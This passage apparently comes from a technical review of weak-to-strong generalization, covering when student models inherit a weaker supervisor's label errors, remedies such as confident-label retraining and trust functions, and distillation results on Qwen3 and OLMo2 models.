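When the features do not overlap, b is 0 and only the difference between u and ℓ matters. The example below uses a balanced test set (t = 0.5) and the earlier values M = |a|² = 20 and p = 2, where p determines the supervisor's error from label noise.

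| Supervisor's data, ℓ | Pseudolabelled data, u | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 5.05 | −3.05 |

In the second row, balancing the pseudolabelled data makes the student inherit all of the supervisor's background error, and only the gain from filtering label noise remains. In general, the student does worse than its supervisor when

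M × ((u − ℓ)² − (0.5 − ℓ)²) > p − 1

For ℓ = 0.4 and u = 0.1, this means M must exceed 12.5(p − 1). If ℓ is below 0.25, no value of u from 0 to 0.5 satisfies the condition, so a supervisor trained on very unbalanced data still produces some gain in this model.

The team's four image datasets contain these spurious cues:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious cue | Original minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
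| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | age | gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | object | background | 0% |

Balancing the pseudolabelled data raised the average gain only when the supervisor had also trained on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern on the datasets where that group was clearly defined. Within each comparison, the supervisor stayed the same, so a smaller gain also meant a less accurate student.

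Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary training, they retrain the student on the pseudolabelled examples on which it is most confident, using the loss (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability that the student gives to the pseudolabel and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss penalizes confident disagreement with the pseudolabel less than cross-entropy does. When P is 0.01, cross-entropy is about 4.6, but the new loss with q = 0.5 is 1.8.

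Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair and data mix. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose by 21.1%. All three failures occurred when the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the pseudolabelled data were balanced. In that setting, leaving out the selection of confident examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while returning to the cross-entropy loss lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0.

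The selection helps there partly because it removes more minority examples than majority ones, which brings u closer to ℓ. If a developer had balanced the data to protect the minority group, the selection would undo some of that balance, even though the group's accuracy usually rises.

### Inherited errors in recent language models

The 2026 evidence comes from experiments that compare ordinary training with methods designed to stop students from copying errors. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the supervisor assigns probabilities to each possible next token. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the student and, as its supervisor, a Qwen3-4B model that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics. They also tested an alternative that takes the difference between this supervisor's outputs and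 those of the same 4B model before reinforcement learning, then adds it to the original student's outputs. Errors common to both versions of the 4B model then tend to cancel.

Both methods trained on mathematics, and the team also tested them on science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and on following instructions (IFBench):

| Model | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 38.9 | 26.3 |
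| Supervisor | 48.8 | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student after plain distillation | 46.5 | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student after distilling the difference | 51.8 | 56.5 | 27.0 |

Plain distillation lowered the student's IFBench score by 0.4 points, which Yu and colleagues consider consistent with the student absorbing the supervisor's limitations. This is weak evidence of inherited error, because the drop is small and the supervisor scored only 0.3 points below the student, so there was little weakness to absorb. The mathematics results are more informative, because the plain student ended up below its supervisor while the student trained on the difference ended up above it. However, the supervisor was weaker only in the sense of being smaller, and it was far better at mathematics than the student was before training.

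Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, measure the harm from wrong labels more clearly. They trained some students on pseudolabels and others on the same number of true labels, then tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is the accuracy lost by using the supervisor's labels instead of the true ones.

| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Before training | Supervisor's labels | True labels | Loss |
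|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 0.6 |
| | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 2.7 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 2.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 1.4 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 |

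All eight students improved, including one that started 30 points above its supervisor, so none simply imitated its supervisor. But the loss grew with size among the OLMo2 students and mostly shrank with size among the Qwen3 students. So the 2023 finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not mean that errors harm larger students less in every model family. The table does not separate mistakes the student copied from things it failed to learn.

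The team addressed this with a small network, called a trust function, that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether each label is right. Training on the most trusted labels raised OLMo2-13B from 74.7% to 80.9%, close to the result with true labels. Training on the supervisor's most confident labels raised it only to 75.1%, probably because the supervisor was confident about many of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues had found that selecting confident labels helped when labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) justifies such filtering on the grounds that it lowers the error rate α in Lang and colleagues' bound. But the bound also depends on expansion, and the confident mistakes that remain may have few correctly labelled neighbours.

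On chess puzzles, about 4.7% of the supervisor's trusted moves differed from the official solution, but a chess engine rated many of them as equally good or better. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves with the official ones, all four students they tested became slightly less accurate. An experiment that counts every departure from the reference labels as an error can therefore overstate how much error a student inherits.

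The trust function needs true labels from a similar task, and it became less reliable when the team applied it to a different kind of task. The team acknowledges that it could also amplify biases in the supervisor's internal features. If its training labels share the supervisor's mistake, it will learn to rate that mistake as trustworthy.

### Whether a strong enough student copies every error

One general argument is that weak-to-strong generalization must eventually fail as students get stronger. A large enough student can compute the same function as its supervisor, and that function fits the pseudolabels better than the true function does. With enough labels, the better fit should outweigh any initial bias toward the true function, and the student should reproduce all of the supervisor's errors.

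EleutherAI's explanation of the gain fits this argument. In Bayesian terms, the pseudolabels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but pretraining gives the student a prior that favours the truth. The outcome depends on the number of labels and on how improbable the supervisor's rule is under that prior.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of examples, and an ideal Bayesian student compares two explanations of the labels, the supervisor's exact rule and the truth with random errors. Each label typically multiplies the odds of the supervisor's rule by about 1.65. If the odds start at a million to one against that rule, about 28 labels make it the more likely explanation. If the rule is so complicated that the odds against it start at 2 to the power of 100 million to one, it takes about 140 million labels. Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian students, but the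 calculation fits the planted-error tests, where students learned a simple rule about length quickly and a real supervisor's errors more slowly.

The distillation experiments described earlier also fit the argument. When students larger than their teachers trained on enough teacher-labelled text, their loss rose back to the teachers' level. Busbridge and colleagues likewise explain this by saying that the larger student can represent the teacher's function, and that enough examples determine that function. They add that this explains the students' final loss but not why they outperform their teachers before reaching it.

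The agreement results do not contradict this, because Burns and colleagues increased the student's size without supplying unlimited labels. A larger student may be better at imitation, but it also usually knows more about the task, and with limited labels that knowledge can have the stronger effect. A student somewhat larger than its supervisor may also be unable to imitate it exactly, since reproducing another network's particular mistakes can take much more capacity than that network has. The argument therefore gives no student size at which the gain must disappear. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, a very wide student can still filter errors if pseudolabels are scarce enough.

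Future students could learn more of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues note that their students had not been pretrained to imitate small models, whereas a model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Pretraining on text written by weaker models could also make those models easier to imitate. In the extreme case, an experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the gain nearly vanished even though the student was no larger. Goel and colleagues also found smaller improvements when the supervisor and student made similar mistakes.

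Most of the bounds do not cover these cases. Liu and colleagues assume fixed features and squared loss in their theory, and they also kept the pretrained features frozen in their image experiments. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes its features, as seen in the rise from 72% to 78%. The confidence term also makes the student's training target depend on its own answers, so the student is no longer trained to fit its supervisor as closely as possible.

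On-policy distillation comes closer to the theory in one respect, because it minimizes KL(student, supervisor), the direction that Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version of the misfit theorem requires. But their theorem also requires a convex class of students and a fixed distribution of inputs. In on-policy distillation, the inputs include the student's own partial answers, which change as it learns, and IFBench tests the student on tasks that were not in its training data.
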